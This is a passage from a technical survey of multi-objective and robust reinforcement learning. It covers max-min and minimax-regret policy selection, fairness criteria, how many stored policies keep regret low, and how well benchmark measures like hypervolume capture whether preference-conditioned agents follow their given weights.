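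$$\lambda\, P(\pi) + (1-\lambda)\, R(\pi),$$

where $P(\pi)$ is the policy's value under the best guess, also known as the nominal reward, and $R(\pi)$ is its worst-case value.

They use parametric linear programming, so no one has to choose $\lambda$ in advance. The technique starts at one end of the range of $\lambda$ and moves from solution to solution, recording each value at which the best policy changes. This gives the complete trade-off curve, from which the decision-maker picks a point. Caution thus becomes one of two objectives, and the method returns a set of policies, as the algorithms for convex coverage sets do.

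Suppose the robot's engineers think a weight of 0.8 on speed is most likely, but want some protection in case they are wrong.

| Policy | Value at the best guess | Worst-case value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent B, 10 percent D | 7.3 | 7.3 | $\lambda \leq 0.375$ |
| B | 7.8 | 7 | $0.375 \leq \lambda \leq 0.625$ |
| A | 11.4 | 1 | $\lambda \geq 0.625$ |

Moving to B gives up 0.3 of guaranteed value and gains 0.5 under the best guess of the reward. Moving from B to A gains another 3.6 under that guess but loses nearly all of the guaranteed value.

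Xu and Mannor tested the method on the problem of when to replace an aging machine. The machine's running costs rise with age, as does the uncertainty about them, and its owner can replace it at a known price. The policy with the lowest nominal, or expected, cost had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy lowered the worst-case cost by about 12 percent, to 25.68, and raised the nominal cost by about 12 percent, to 18.76.

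The worst case here is extreme because the method treats the uncertainty in each state as independent, so every running cost can be at the top of its range at once. Xu and Mannor also simulated each policy with 300 random draws of the costs. Policies chosen mainly for their nominal cost did well on average but worse when the score penalised large costs heavily. If the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the best compromise may depend on how the agent reached its current state, which makes the problem intractable in general.

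The trade-off exists because a single policy has to serve both the best guess and the worst case. If the robot learns the customer's weight before each shift, adding A to a set that contains B and D raises the value at the best guess from 7.8 to 11.4 and leaves the worst-case value at 7.3. The engineers do have to prepare one more policy.

### Max-min as a standard of fairness

The same mathematics applies to a problem in which no reward is uncertain. Suppose the robot's customers care about speed and its owner cares about saving energy. A designer who wants to treat them fairly may try to maximize the lower of the two scores. As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out, this is equivalent to planning for the worst weighting, since a weighted average of the scores is never below the lowest one. But waiting for more information would not help here, because all the objectives count at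 once.

*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a simple training procedure for several agents. It runs the current policy a number of times, averages each agent's total reward, adjusts the policy to help the agent with the lowest average, and then repeats. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops a theory based on linear programming and an algorithm that needs no model of the environment. It adds a bonus for randomness, which singles out one policy where several would otherwise tie. On the tasks tested, the algorithm achieved a higher minimum reward than existing methods.

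The max-min rule compares policies only by their lowest score, so a policy can tie with a better one. In one example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the returns (1, 1) and (1, 2) are both max-min solutions, although the second is better. At least one max-min solution is Pareto-optimal if the set of achievable returns is closed and bounded. The designer can find such a solution by maximising the sum of the scores among the tied policies.

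Other standards of fairness also take the better-off into account. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2022) maximises Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of the objectives. By this measure the robot's policy B scores about 7.5, while the max-min mixture of B and D scores at most 7.3. Compared with the mixture, B gives the customers 0.7 more in speed and the owner 0.3 less in energy saving. Fan and colleagues judge each run by its own totals, so their agent's choices have to depend on the rewards accumulated so far. Their version of Q-learning achieved higher Nash welfare than methods based on weighted sums, including mixtures of policies that were each optimal for some weighting.

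Designers can also use the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts the scores and gives the lowest one the most weight without ignoring the others. For the robot, B is better than the mixture if the lower score has less than 70 percent of the weight, and worse if it has more. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) argue in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a single fair policy is not enough when users' preferences are unknown or change. They learn a set of policies meant to be fair for every preference, and find that memory and randomisation both improve fairness. A policy that remembers past rewards can favour an objective that has fallen behind.

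In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) use fairness to decide which policies to keep. To compare two policies, they sort each one's scores from lowest to highest and compute the running totals. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. Policy A's running totals are 1 and 15, and B's are 7 and 15, so B dominates A. B also dominates C, D and E, so a designer using this rule would keep only B. Michailidis and colleagues also provide an adjustable version for designers who want a less strict rule. In transport-planning problems based on Xi'an and Amsterdam, their methods outperformed common multi-objective approaches, especially with many objectives.

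## How many policies are enough to keep regret low

A worst-case guarantee leaves out how much better another policy would have been for a particular customer. Regret measures that difference. For a policy $\pi$ and a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \mathbf{w}) = V^*(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi},$$

where $V^*(\mathbf{w})$ is the value of the best policy for those weights. The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve:

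$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\mathbf{w} \in \mathcal{W}}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \mathbf{w}).$$

Maximin planning focuses most on weights under which every policy does badly. Regret may be low under these weights, because the agent could not have done much better.

### Guaranteeing more or losing less

The two criteria favour different mixtures of the robot's policies.

| Mixture | Expected return | Lowest value | Largest regret |
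|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent B, 10 percent D (maximin) | (7.3, 7.3) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 75 percent B, 25 percent A (minimax regret) | (9.5, 5.5) | 5.5 | 4.5 |

With two objectives, a single policy's regret is always largest when all the weight is on one of them. A customer who cares only about speed could have had 14 from policy A, and one who cares only about energy saving could have had 10 from policy D. The maximin mixture loses 6.7 for the first customer and 2.7 for the second. The other mixture loses 4.5 for each, and no policy can reduce both losses further. However, its guarantee is 5.5, lower than the maximin mixture's 7.3.

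Regret also has a weakness, because the best choice can depend on a policy that nobody would use. Suppose the engineers discover a policy F with return vector (0, 13). A customer who cares only about energy saving could now get 13, so the mixture of A and B would lose 7.5 for that customer. The regret-optimal choice therefore changes from the mixture to policy B alone, which loses 6 for either customer, even though F itself is not chosen.

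### Choosing after the weights are known

If the robot learns the weights before each shift, the engineers can store $k$ policies and use the set-max policy. They then want to solve

$$\min_{\{\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_k\}}\ \max_{\mathbf{w} \in \mathcal{W}}\ \min_{i}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi_i, \mathbf{w}).$$

With deterministic policies, the best sets for the robot are as follows.

| Policies stored | Best set | Largest regret | Weight on speed where it occurs |
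|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | A and D | about 1.09 | 9/22 |
| 3 | A, B and D | 0 | none |

A set of policies helps much more under the regret criterion than under the maximin criterion. Under maximin, the adversary chose a compromise weight of 0.3, so a set could guarantee no more than the best randomised policy. Under the regret criterion, the regret at that weight is zero once the set contains B or D, since both are optimal there.

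The best single policy, B, is not in the best pair. Engineers who started with B and added the most useful second policy would choose A, and a customer who cares only about energy saving would then lose 3. Building a set one policy at a time can therefore give a worse result than choosing all the policies together.

Choosing only from the convex coverage set can also be a mistake. If policy B failed its safety test, the best single deterministic policy would be E, with a largest regret of 8 compared with 9 for A. No weighting makes E the best policy, even with B gone, but it is a tolerable compromise for everyone. This problem disappears if the agent may randomise because, as Oh and Kim point out, a regret-optimal mixture needs only potentially optimal policies.

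### Finding the policies that can cause regret

For a single policy, the largest regret occurs at a corner of the set of possible rewards. The set of non-negative weights that sum to 1 has only one corner per objective, so a linear program can list them all. But if an expert gives separate upper and lower bounds for each of 320 state-action pairs, there are $2^{320}$ corners. In 2009 Xu and Mannor proved that finding the minimax regret for uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP.

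In their 2010 paper, Regan and Boutilier handle this by listing policies instead of corners. In their formulation, the adversary chooses both a reward and a rival policy to show how much the agent has lost. For any reward, the most damaging rival is a policy that is optimal for that reward. The adversary therefore needs only the policies that are optimal for some possible reward, and for each one a small linear program finds the reward that makes it most damaging.

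Their procedure repeats two steps. It finds the best policy against the rivals listed so far, then adds to the list the rival and reward that give this policy the most regret. For the robot, the list might start with rival A at weight 1, against which A itself has no regret. A's regret is largest against D at weight 0, where it is 9, so the procedure adds that pair. The best policy against both rivals is the mixture with a regret of 4.5 against each. No rival gives it more regret, so the procedure stops.

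The πWitness algorithm finds the potentially optimal policies. It starts the set with a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary reward, then tests changes that take a different action in one state and follow the old policy afterwards. If a changed policy would beat every policy in the set under some possible reward, that reward is a "witness" that the set is missing a policy. The algorithm then finds the optimal policy for the witness reward and adds it to the set.

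In the earlier street-and-bridge example, the algorithm needs only two witnesses. It starts from Fast, which returns (6, 0), and tests driving carefully on the street and fast on the bridge. This returns (2, 2), and its advantage over Fast is largest when all the weight is on energy saving. The best policy for that weight is Careful, which returns (0, 6), so the algorithm adds it. It then tests driving as in Careful, but fast on the street. This returns (4, 4) and beats both stored policies at equal weights. It is also the best policy at those weights, and after adding it the algorithm finds no more witnesses.

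If every state is a possible starting state, the algorithm can't stop before the set is complete. An incomplete set lacks an optimal policy for some reward. By a standard theorem, some change to a single action improves the best stored policy for that reward. The changed policy then beats every stored policy for that reward, so the test will find a witness. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of policies in the finished set.

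### How the number of policies grows

The difficulty is the number of policies needed to keep regret low. Regan and Boutilier generated random problems with 64 states and varied how many numbers in the reward were unknown. They averaged the results over 20 problems of each kind.

| Unknown reward numbers | Potentially optimal policies | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
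| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered far less. With a reward that depended on two features of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies only from 3.5 to 11.3.

Regan and Boutilier then considered an adversary that has only some of the policies. Let $\epsilon$ be the most that the best policy in this partial set can fall short of the optimum under any possible reward. They prove that a policy computed with the partial set has a maximum regret within $2\epsilon$ of the minimax regret. It is in fact within $\epsilon$, because the partial set understates any policy's regret by at most $\epsilon$, and the minimax regret computed with it never exceeds the true minimax regret.

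This $\epsilon$ is also the worst-case regret of an agent that stores the partial set and picks a policy from it once the reward is known, so a designer can use $\epsilon$ to judge the set for either purpose.

In problems with 256 states and six unknown reward numbers, the computed minimax regret was within 2 percent of the true figure after 500 policies. With 128 states, 300 were enough. Generating the first 500 took under two hours on average, and each regret calculation then took less than half a second. But the 2 percent is the error in the regret of one policy that must serve for every reward, so it does not directly measure how much a user would lose by choosing from the 500.

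*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, a follow-up by Regan and Boutilier (2011), does measure that loss. Much like optimistic linear support, its algorithm adds each new policy at the corner where the set falls furthest short. In random problems with 128 states, $\epsilon$ fell to well under 1 percent of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1 percent after 2,000.

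A small share of the policies was not enough in a more realistic problem, a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. Its reward had 12 unknown numbers, and to keep the calculations fast the researchers could store less than 5 percent of the potentially optimal policies. After about 40 answers from a caregiver had narrowed down the reward, the guaranteed limit on regret stayed at roughly 18 percent of its starting level. It reached zero only when the researchers kept replacing policies that the answers had ruled out.

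Oh and Kim found a faster way to compute the complete set of potentially optimal policies. Each of these policies is optimal for a region of rewards with flat boundaries, and neighbouring regions share a boundary. Their algorithm crosses every boundary of a region, solves the problem for rewards on the other side, and repeats this for each new region it finds. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies, whereas πWitness slows down as its set grows because every test compares a policy with all the others.

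In their largest experiment, with 64 states, five actions and four reward dimensions, there were about 10,700 potentially optimal policies. That is a thousand times as many as Regan and Boutilier found with four unknown reward numbers, so these counts depend heavily on how researchers generate their random problems. πWitness, which prioritises the most promising policies, needed 56 of them to bring the error in the minimax regret below 10 percent and 72 to bring it below 5 percent. A faster version of Oh and Kim's method, which doesn't prioritise policies, needed 575 and 730. It took 19 and 26 seconds, compared with 147 and 243 for πWitness, but πWitness would be better for a designer who has to approve every policy, because it needs far fewer.

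### Choosing exactly k policies

Two papers from August 2026 start from a limit on the number of policies. Both allow uncertain transition probabilities, so some of their results do not apply to problems where only the reward is unknown.

Lutz and colleagues call their problem k-adaptable policy synthesis. The designer has a finite list of candidate worlds and prepares $k$ deterministic, memoryless policies. The true world becomes known before the agent acts, and the agent uses whichever policy suits that world best. They exclude policies with memory because an agent following one could work out which world it was in and then switch behavior, so a single policy could serve as several.

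Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for $k = 1$, using a classic logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to determine whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a second list is satisfied, where any one of up to three settings satisfies a clause. They build one world per clause. In each world, the agent passes through one state per variable, chooses true or false in each, and collects a reward as soon as a choice satisfies that world's clause. A single policy has zero regret in every world exactly when its choices solve the puzzle.

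The worlds in this proof have different transition probabilities, because the same choice ends the run in one world but not in another. If the worlds instead share transition probabilities, the list of rewards is finite and policies may randomise, a linear program solves the case $k = 1$.

The KAPS algorithm is exact. An outer search divides the worlds into $k$ groups, and an inner search looks for the best policy for each group. Both discard options that cannot lead to an improvement. For example, adding a world to a group can never reduce the group's regret, so if a group of just two worlds already has high regret, KAPS can rule out every division that puts them together.

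The experiments used six kinds of problem. The table gives the smallest version of each and the lowest worst-case regret a single policy can achieve on it.

| Problem | Candidate worlds | What differs between them | Regret with one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 7 | Positions of holes in the ice | 1.00 |
| Power management | 6 | Rate of requests, price of energy | 5.92 |
| Cliff Walking | 5 | Wind | 0.66 |
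| Disaster Rescue | 12 | Obstacles, a swamp | 0.34 |
| Taxi | 6 | Weather, passengers, payments | 12.5 |
| Maintenance | 18 | Costs of repair and replacement | 555 |

In every environment, the largest drop in regret came from adding a second policy. In Frozen Lake and power management, the second policy reduced regret to zero. Frozen Lake's only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so a regret of 1.00 means that any single policy almost always fails in some layout where a tailored policy would almost always succeed. Yet two policies are enough to include an optimal one for each of the seven layouts.

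Maintenance is the only one of the six problems in which only the reward varies. Its regret looks large because the discount factor is 0.999, so a steady loss of 0.555 per step adds up to 555. Adding a second policy substantially reduced the regret here too. KAPS proved its pairs of policies optimal within about 100 seconds, even when the problem had about 500 states or 100 candidate worlds.

All these lists of worlds are short, and a designer could always eliminate regret by preparing one policy per world. The experiments show that two policies can achieve much of the reduction in regret that 5 to 18 policies would. They do not test whether two could replace the thousands of policies that Regan and Boutilier found.

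### Checking a portfolio when the dynamics are uncertain

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) allows infinitely many candidate environments. In its introductory example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount $p$ between 0 and 1. The controller can use any calibration $c$ that is a multiple of 1/8, and succeeds with probability $1 - (p-c)^2$.

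The best single calibration is 1/2, with a worst-case regret of 1/4. Storing the three calibrations 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces this to 1/16, and storing five, at intervals of 1/4, reduces it to 1/64. With better placement, two calibrations are enough for 1/16 and four are enough for 1/64. The two are 1/4 and 3/4, and the true slip is never more than 1/4 from the nearer one. In both arrangements, halving the largest distance from the true slip to the nearest stored calibration divides the worst-case regret by four.

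Regret is easy to calculate in this example, but not in general. Engelen and colleagues prove that checking whether a portfolio keeps regret below a given limit is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. This holds even if the policies are deterministic, the process never returns to an earlier state, and the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent of the others. Choosing a portfolio is harder still when the uncertainties at different pairs can be linked.

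When only the reward is unknown, a designer can at least confine the check to finitely many corners. Engelen and colleagues give an example where that shortcut fails. Two policies are equally good if an unknown probability $x$ is 0 or 1, but in between one of them leads by

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

The lead is greatest at $x = 4 - 2\sqrt{3}$, about 0.54, where it is about 0.07. It is zero at both extremes, so checking only those would miss the difference between the policies. The formula is not linear because one of the policies can pass through the same uncertain step repeatedly.

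A simple method for practical use, which comes without a guarantee, divides the range of possible environments into 100 cells, finds an optimal policy for the middle of each, and records how much each policy could lose in every cell. It then groups policies with similar losses and keeps one from each group. The tests involved a drone crossing three grids of different sizes in uncertain wind, and the cooling of a data center. The figures below are the largest regrets over 1,000 random environments, averaged over three repetitions, so they may understate the true worst case.

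| Problem | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | 5 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone grid | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Medium drone grid | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Large drone grid | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Data center | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 0.80 |

The second policy again made the biggest difference, this time with a continuous range of environments, though only two unknown quantities defined that range. On the large drone grid, going from two policies to five hardly helped, but ten reduced the regret to less than a fifth of its level with two. Adding policies can therefore still reduce regret substantially after several additions have had little effect.

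These figures assume that the agent knows which policy in the portfolio is best. If it has to find out by trial and error, a larger portfolio takes longer. With ten policies for the data center, the agent had identified the best one in only about half of the test runs after 10,000 trials, although by then the policy it recommended was nearly as good.

### Variety as insurance against change

Designers can also prepare for environments they cannot list in advance. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train several policies in one environment and reward them for behaving differently from each other. A policy receives this bonus only while its ordinary return is close to the best achievable. When the environment changes, the agent tries each policy once and keeps the one with the highest return.

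The theory covers changes to the environment after which the best policy was already nearly optimal in training and would behave the same way in both environments. For example, an obstacle might block the shortest path but leave a slightly longer one open.

On three simulated robots that faced obstacles, sudden pushes and motor failures, five policies trained with the method were at least as robust as one or five policies trained the ordinary way. The results for a running robot illustrate why several policies help. Without a push, the five policies' returns ranged from −72 to −133. At a push of strength 500, the policy that had been worst became the best, with a return of −284, while the former best fell to −670. Kumar and colleagues chose five policies in advance and leave open how many different situations require.

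### When a few policies can replace thousands

Complete sets can be impractically large even with two objectives. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows that no algorithm can always list the corners of a two-objective Pareto front in polynomial time, because there can be too many of them. An approximate front is easier to compute. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011), this takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, but exponential in the number of objectives.

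Research on databases gives a similar answer for the number of policies. Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets*, consider a shopper who faces a huge list of cars or phones and will judge them by an unknown weighted sum. A website wants to show a short list on which every shopper can find something within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the best score. They prove that a list of about

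$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{(d-1)/2}}$$

items is enough for $d$ attributes, however many products there are, and that in the worst case no shorter list will do, apart from a constant factor. The theorem applies equally to policies if their returns are never negative.

The exponent contains a division by two because, on a smoothly curved front, halving the distance between neighbouring policies cuts the loss to about a quarter. The actuator's regret fell so quickly for the same reason. Without the constant factors, which also depend on $d$, the formula gives these sizes.

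| Objectives | Loss of at most 10 percent | Loss of at most 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 3,162 | 10 million |

The formula helps explain why small sets of policies did so well in the August 2026 experiments with two or three varying quantities, although it does not strictly apply where the transition probabilities change. It is much less encouraging for problems with many objectives.

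The earlier example with ten steps and 20 objectives, whose exact set has 1,024 policies, shows how many policies low regret can require. If each step is worth one point, two policies guarantee every user at least half of the best possible value: one always picks the first objective of each pair, and the other always picks the second. But limiting the loss to 10 percent requires 512 policies. A user may care equally about nine of the steps and not at all about the tenth, so one wrong choice loses a ninth of the value, about 11 percent. For any nine steps, the set must therefore include a policy for each of the 512 patterns of choices.

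Recombining policies with successor features avoids the problem in that example. A designer who has to prepare complete policies can instead keep the set small if the range of preferences is narrower. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study one such range, in which every objective belongs to a different person and the designer has to decide how to balance them. They use the generalised mean

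$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The generalized mean is the ordinary average at $p = 1$, approaches the geometric mean used in Nash welfare as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches the lowest value as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. The uncertainty is therefore only about the value of $p$, however many people there are.

If all rewards are positive, the number of policies needed to guarantee a fraction $\alpha$ of the best value for every $p$ up to 1 is at most proportional to $\ln\kappa / \ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. The proof uses the fact that raising $p$ never lowers a policy's score, so a policy that is optimal at one $p$ still achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best score until the best score has grown by a factor of $1/\alpha$. The best score can grow by a factor of at most $\kappa$ in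 total, which limits the number of policies needed. With $\kappa = 100$, the formula gives about 9 for $\alpha = 0.6$ and 44 for $\alpha = 0.9$, before multiplying by the constant factor.

In a public health problem, where staff decide which patients to contact on a limited budget, three policies were enough for $\alpha = 0.6$. They affected age groups and education levels differently, which gave the staff a choice. But the method treats all objectives symmetrically, so it cannot serve a user who wants one to count for more than another. For the delivery robot, policy B has the highest generalised mean of the five at every $p$ below 1 and ties with A at $p = 1$, so one policy is enough for this whole family of preferences, while weighted sums require three.

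## Whether learned policies follow the preferences they are given

The bounds on how many policies are enough assume that each stored policy is optimal for its weights, or falls short by a known amount. Nobody knows how far a neural network trained on sampled experience is from the optimum. Researchers therefore run the trained policies and score their returns, but different scoring methods can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

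### Four ways to score a set of policies

The most common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the set dominates, measured from a reference point that should be worse than any sensible policy. For the delivery robot's policies A, B and D and the reference point (0, 0), this region has three strips. For energy scores between 0 and 1, policy A allows speeds up to 14, which gives an area of 14. Between 1 and 7, policy B allows speeds up to 8, which adds $8 \times 6 = 48$. Between 7 and 10, only policy D is available, with speeds up to 1, which adds $1 \times 3 = 3$. The hypervolume is therefore 65.

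Expected utility averages over customers. For a set of return vectors $S$, it is

$$\mathrm{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{V} \in S} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}\right].$$

The largest utility loss is the set's worst-case regret. Sparsity measures the gaps between policies. It is calculated by sorting the scores on each objective, squaring the differences between neighbours, adding them all up and dividing by the number of policies minus one. Lower sparsity is supposed to be better because it gives the user a finer choice. In this table, every weight on speed from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

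| Policies in the set | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Largest utility loss | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 65 | 9.45 | 0 | 65 |
| A and D | 23 | 9.34 | 1.09 | 250 |
| B | 56 | 7.5 | 6 | undefined |

Hypervolume ranks B alone far above A and D together, although A and D serve the average customer better and no customer loses more than 1.09 with them. The measure favours policies in the middle of the front, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. The ranking also depends on the reference point, and it reverses at (−10, −10), where A and D together score 363 and B scores 306.

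Sparsity is easier to game, because a cluster of nearly identical policies scores close to zero, which counts as excellent. Calculating the largest utility loss requires the true Pareto front, which Hayes and colleagues list as unknown for the standard robot tasks. Researchers then build a reference front from the best returns found in any run, so missing a good policy does not count as a loss if every algorithm missed it.

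### A good set can still serve its users badly

All four measures depend only on which returns the agent can produce, not on which weights produced them. This is not a problem for a stored set of policies, because the engineers choose from it by measured returns. But a preference-conditioned network selects the behavior from the weights it receives, and these measures can't show whether its selection matches those weights.

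Suppose a network has learned A, B and D perfectly but reverses the weights, so that a customer with a weight of 0.9 on speed gets the policy for 0.1. Its hypervolume is still 65 and its expected utility is still 9.45, because the expected utility formula uses the best policy for each customer even if the network would choose a different one. The customers actually receive 4.35 on average, less than the 7.5 they would get from a network that ignored their weights and always ran B.

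The remedy is to score the return $\mathbf{V}_{\mathbf{w}}$ that the network produces when given $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}_{\mathbf{w}}\right].$$

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) define expected utility this way in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The term therefore refers to two quantities, which differ by more than a factor of two in the robot example.

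Noise further inflates the score in the version with the maximum. If an agent ignores its preference input and is run under 30 different weights, its 30 average returns will still differ slightly by chance. The formula scores each customer using whichever of those averages suits them best.

### The shared test suite

Research groups used to write their own versions of the test problems, and small differences between versions can change the results. To address this, Felten, Alegre and colleagues released two software libraries, described in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023). MO-Gymnasium contains more than 20 environments, each of which returns a vector of rewards after every action. An environment gets a new version number whenever a change to it could affect results. MORL-Baselines contains more than ten algorithms that run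 on these environments. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls MO-Gymnasium the standard testbed.

The environments include Deep Sea Treasure, Super Mario and Minecart. For continuous control, most researchers use simulated robots such as a hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". In these tasks, forward speed usually trades off against energy use, and one version of the hopper adds jump height as an objective.

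Felten and colleagues also published results from ten runs of each algorithm on each environment, which took about three months of computing. On the half-cheetah, two methods based on generalized policy improvement had the best hypervolume and expected utility, while PGMORL and CAPQL, a preference-conditioned method by Lu, Herman and Yu, had better sparsity. PGMORL looked much better when the researchers plotted results against minutes instead of training steps. They did not tune the algorithms thoroughly and call the experiments a proof of concept. They also say that the field has not agreed on which measure to prefer in which setting.

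MO-Gymnasium runs on CPUs, which limits how many runs a researcher can do. *MO-Playground* (2026) moved multi-objective robot tasks to GPUs. De las Heras Molins and colleagues adapted a fast library of games, where training on Snake for half a billion steps takes about three minutes.

### Agents that ignore the preference and still score well

In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues used that library to test whether the usual measures can distinguish an agent that responds to preferences from one that can't. They call an agent controllable if changing the weights changes its behavior in the intended way.

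Their controllable agent used MOPPO, a multi-objective version of the training algorithm PPO, with the weights as an input. They compared it with two agents that never see the weights. One was ordinary PPO, trained on a fixed sum of the rewards, and the other trained under changing weights, as MOPPO did. The tests used Tetris, Snake with many snakes at once, and a simplified battle arena for two teams of five. For each algorithm and game, they trained 30 agents with different random seeds and kept the best, then ran each kept agent under 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

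For the controllable agent, they also calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always came with a higher return, and −1 means that it always came with a lower one.

| Game | Hypervolume, PPO | Hypervolume, MOPPO without weights | Hypervolume, MOPPO with weights | Rank correlations, MOPPO with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
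| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | Clearing lines 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotating 0.70 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 | Avoiding collisions 0.96, food −0.16, eating remains −0.66 |
| Battle arena | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | Experience 0.74, staying alive 0.52, towers 0.06 |

PPO had the highest hypervolume in two of the three games, although changing the preference weights doesn't change its behavior. It also had the highest expected utility in those two games, but its lead was smaller than the spread in the results. It scored well because it was good at those games. A team in the battle arena might well prefer it to a more controllable policy, so controllability cannot replace utility as a measure.

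The correlations show failures that don't appear in the other measures. A player who raised the weight on eating other snakes' remains got fewer remains. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the reward design is the cause. The penalty for a collision is 100 times the reward for a piece of remains, and the weights have to sum to 1, so raising the weight on remains mostly reduces the penalty for collisions, and the snake can die earlier and have less time to eat.

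In Tetris, the network adapted to new preferences without further training, as intended. Halfway through a 1,000-step game, the researchers switched the weights from fast drops and cleared lines to rotation alone, and the agent soon began rotating pieces much more often.

Even an optimal agent can have a rank correlation below 1. When the robot's policies A, B and D are assigned perfectly to ten evenly spaced weights, the correlation on speed is only 0.92, because many weights share a policy. With three objectives, the correlation can be well below 1, because the best return on one objective also depends on how the rest of the weight is split between the other two. The researchers also kept one agent out of 30, so their figures don't measure how often training produces a controllable one.

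### Relabelled experience can shrink the range of preferences

A network can also fail to follow preferences that it would otherwise have followed. In September 2026 Bonin and colleagues traced one cause to hindsight relabelling, a popular method for reusing data. The agent replaces the preference it was asked to follow with the trade-off it achieved, then trains on the altered record. The idea comes from goal-reaching tasks, where a robot that misses its target has still shown how to reach the place where it ended up.

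Relabelling suits trade-offs less well than goals that are places to reach, though. Suppose a hopper has to balance speed against energy, shuffles forward briefly and falls over. Relabelling turns this episode into an example of how to act under a preference for exactly that outcome. After many such episodes, the training data covers only a narrow range of preference weights.

Bonin and colleagues tested four preference-conditioned algorithms on nine MO-Gymnasium tasks, for a total of 36 combinations. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, and most combinations had 16 random seeds. Relabelling clearly lowered expected utility in 19 combinations and raised it in one. The largest drop, on the half-cheetah task, was four times the standard deviation between runs.

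Part of the harm in earlier implementations came from the usual formula for turning scores into weights, which first sets negative scores to zero. The score for energy use is always negative, so the relabelled preference never put any weight on energy. Correcting this eliminated the harm on one task, a four-legged "ant" with two objectives. The 19 harmful cases are those that remained after the correction.

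To measure the lost range, they counted a preference as abandoned if its utility fell below 90 percent of what the same algorithm achieved without relabelling. In the harmed combinations, relabelling abandoned 69 percent of preferences on average. They then replaced the requested weights with a blend,

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{used}} = 0.75\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{requested}} + 0.25\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{achieved}},$$

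and the abandoned share fell to 6 percent. The blend repaired 16 of the 19 harmed combinations with no tuning, and made one previously unaffected combination worse.

Several further tests support this explanation. On the two-objective hopper, relabelling half of the stored steps did no harm, but relabelling all of them did severe harm, so keeping the original preferences for half the steps was enough to protect the range. Making the relabels less noisy recovered only 7 percent of the loss. Relabelling with randomly drawn preferences, which is closer to what envelope Q-learning does, had no clear effect on the two tasks tested.

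The value estimates also fitted the relabelled data better than the original data in 34 of the 36 combinations. An engineer who watched only the training error would have thought learning was going well. The evidence is limited to simulated control tasks with two or three objectives. The count of abandoned preferences comes from the returns on each run's front, so it would not detect a network that had the right policies but gave them to the wrong users.

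### What better networks change

Most preference-conditioned agents use small, plain neural networks, although researchers working with a single reward have found much better designs. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, August 2026) uses one of these designs in CAPQL and leaves the rest of the algorithm almost unchanged. The new network rescales its inputs, internal signals and parameters to keep them in a stable range. It also predicts a probability for each of 101 possible values of the weighted return, whereas the original CAPQL predicts only an average.

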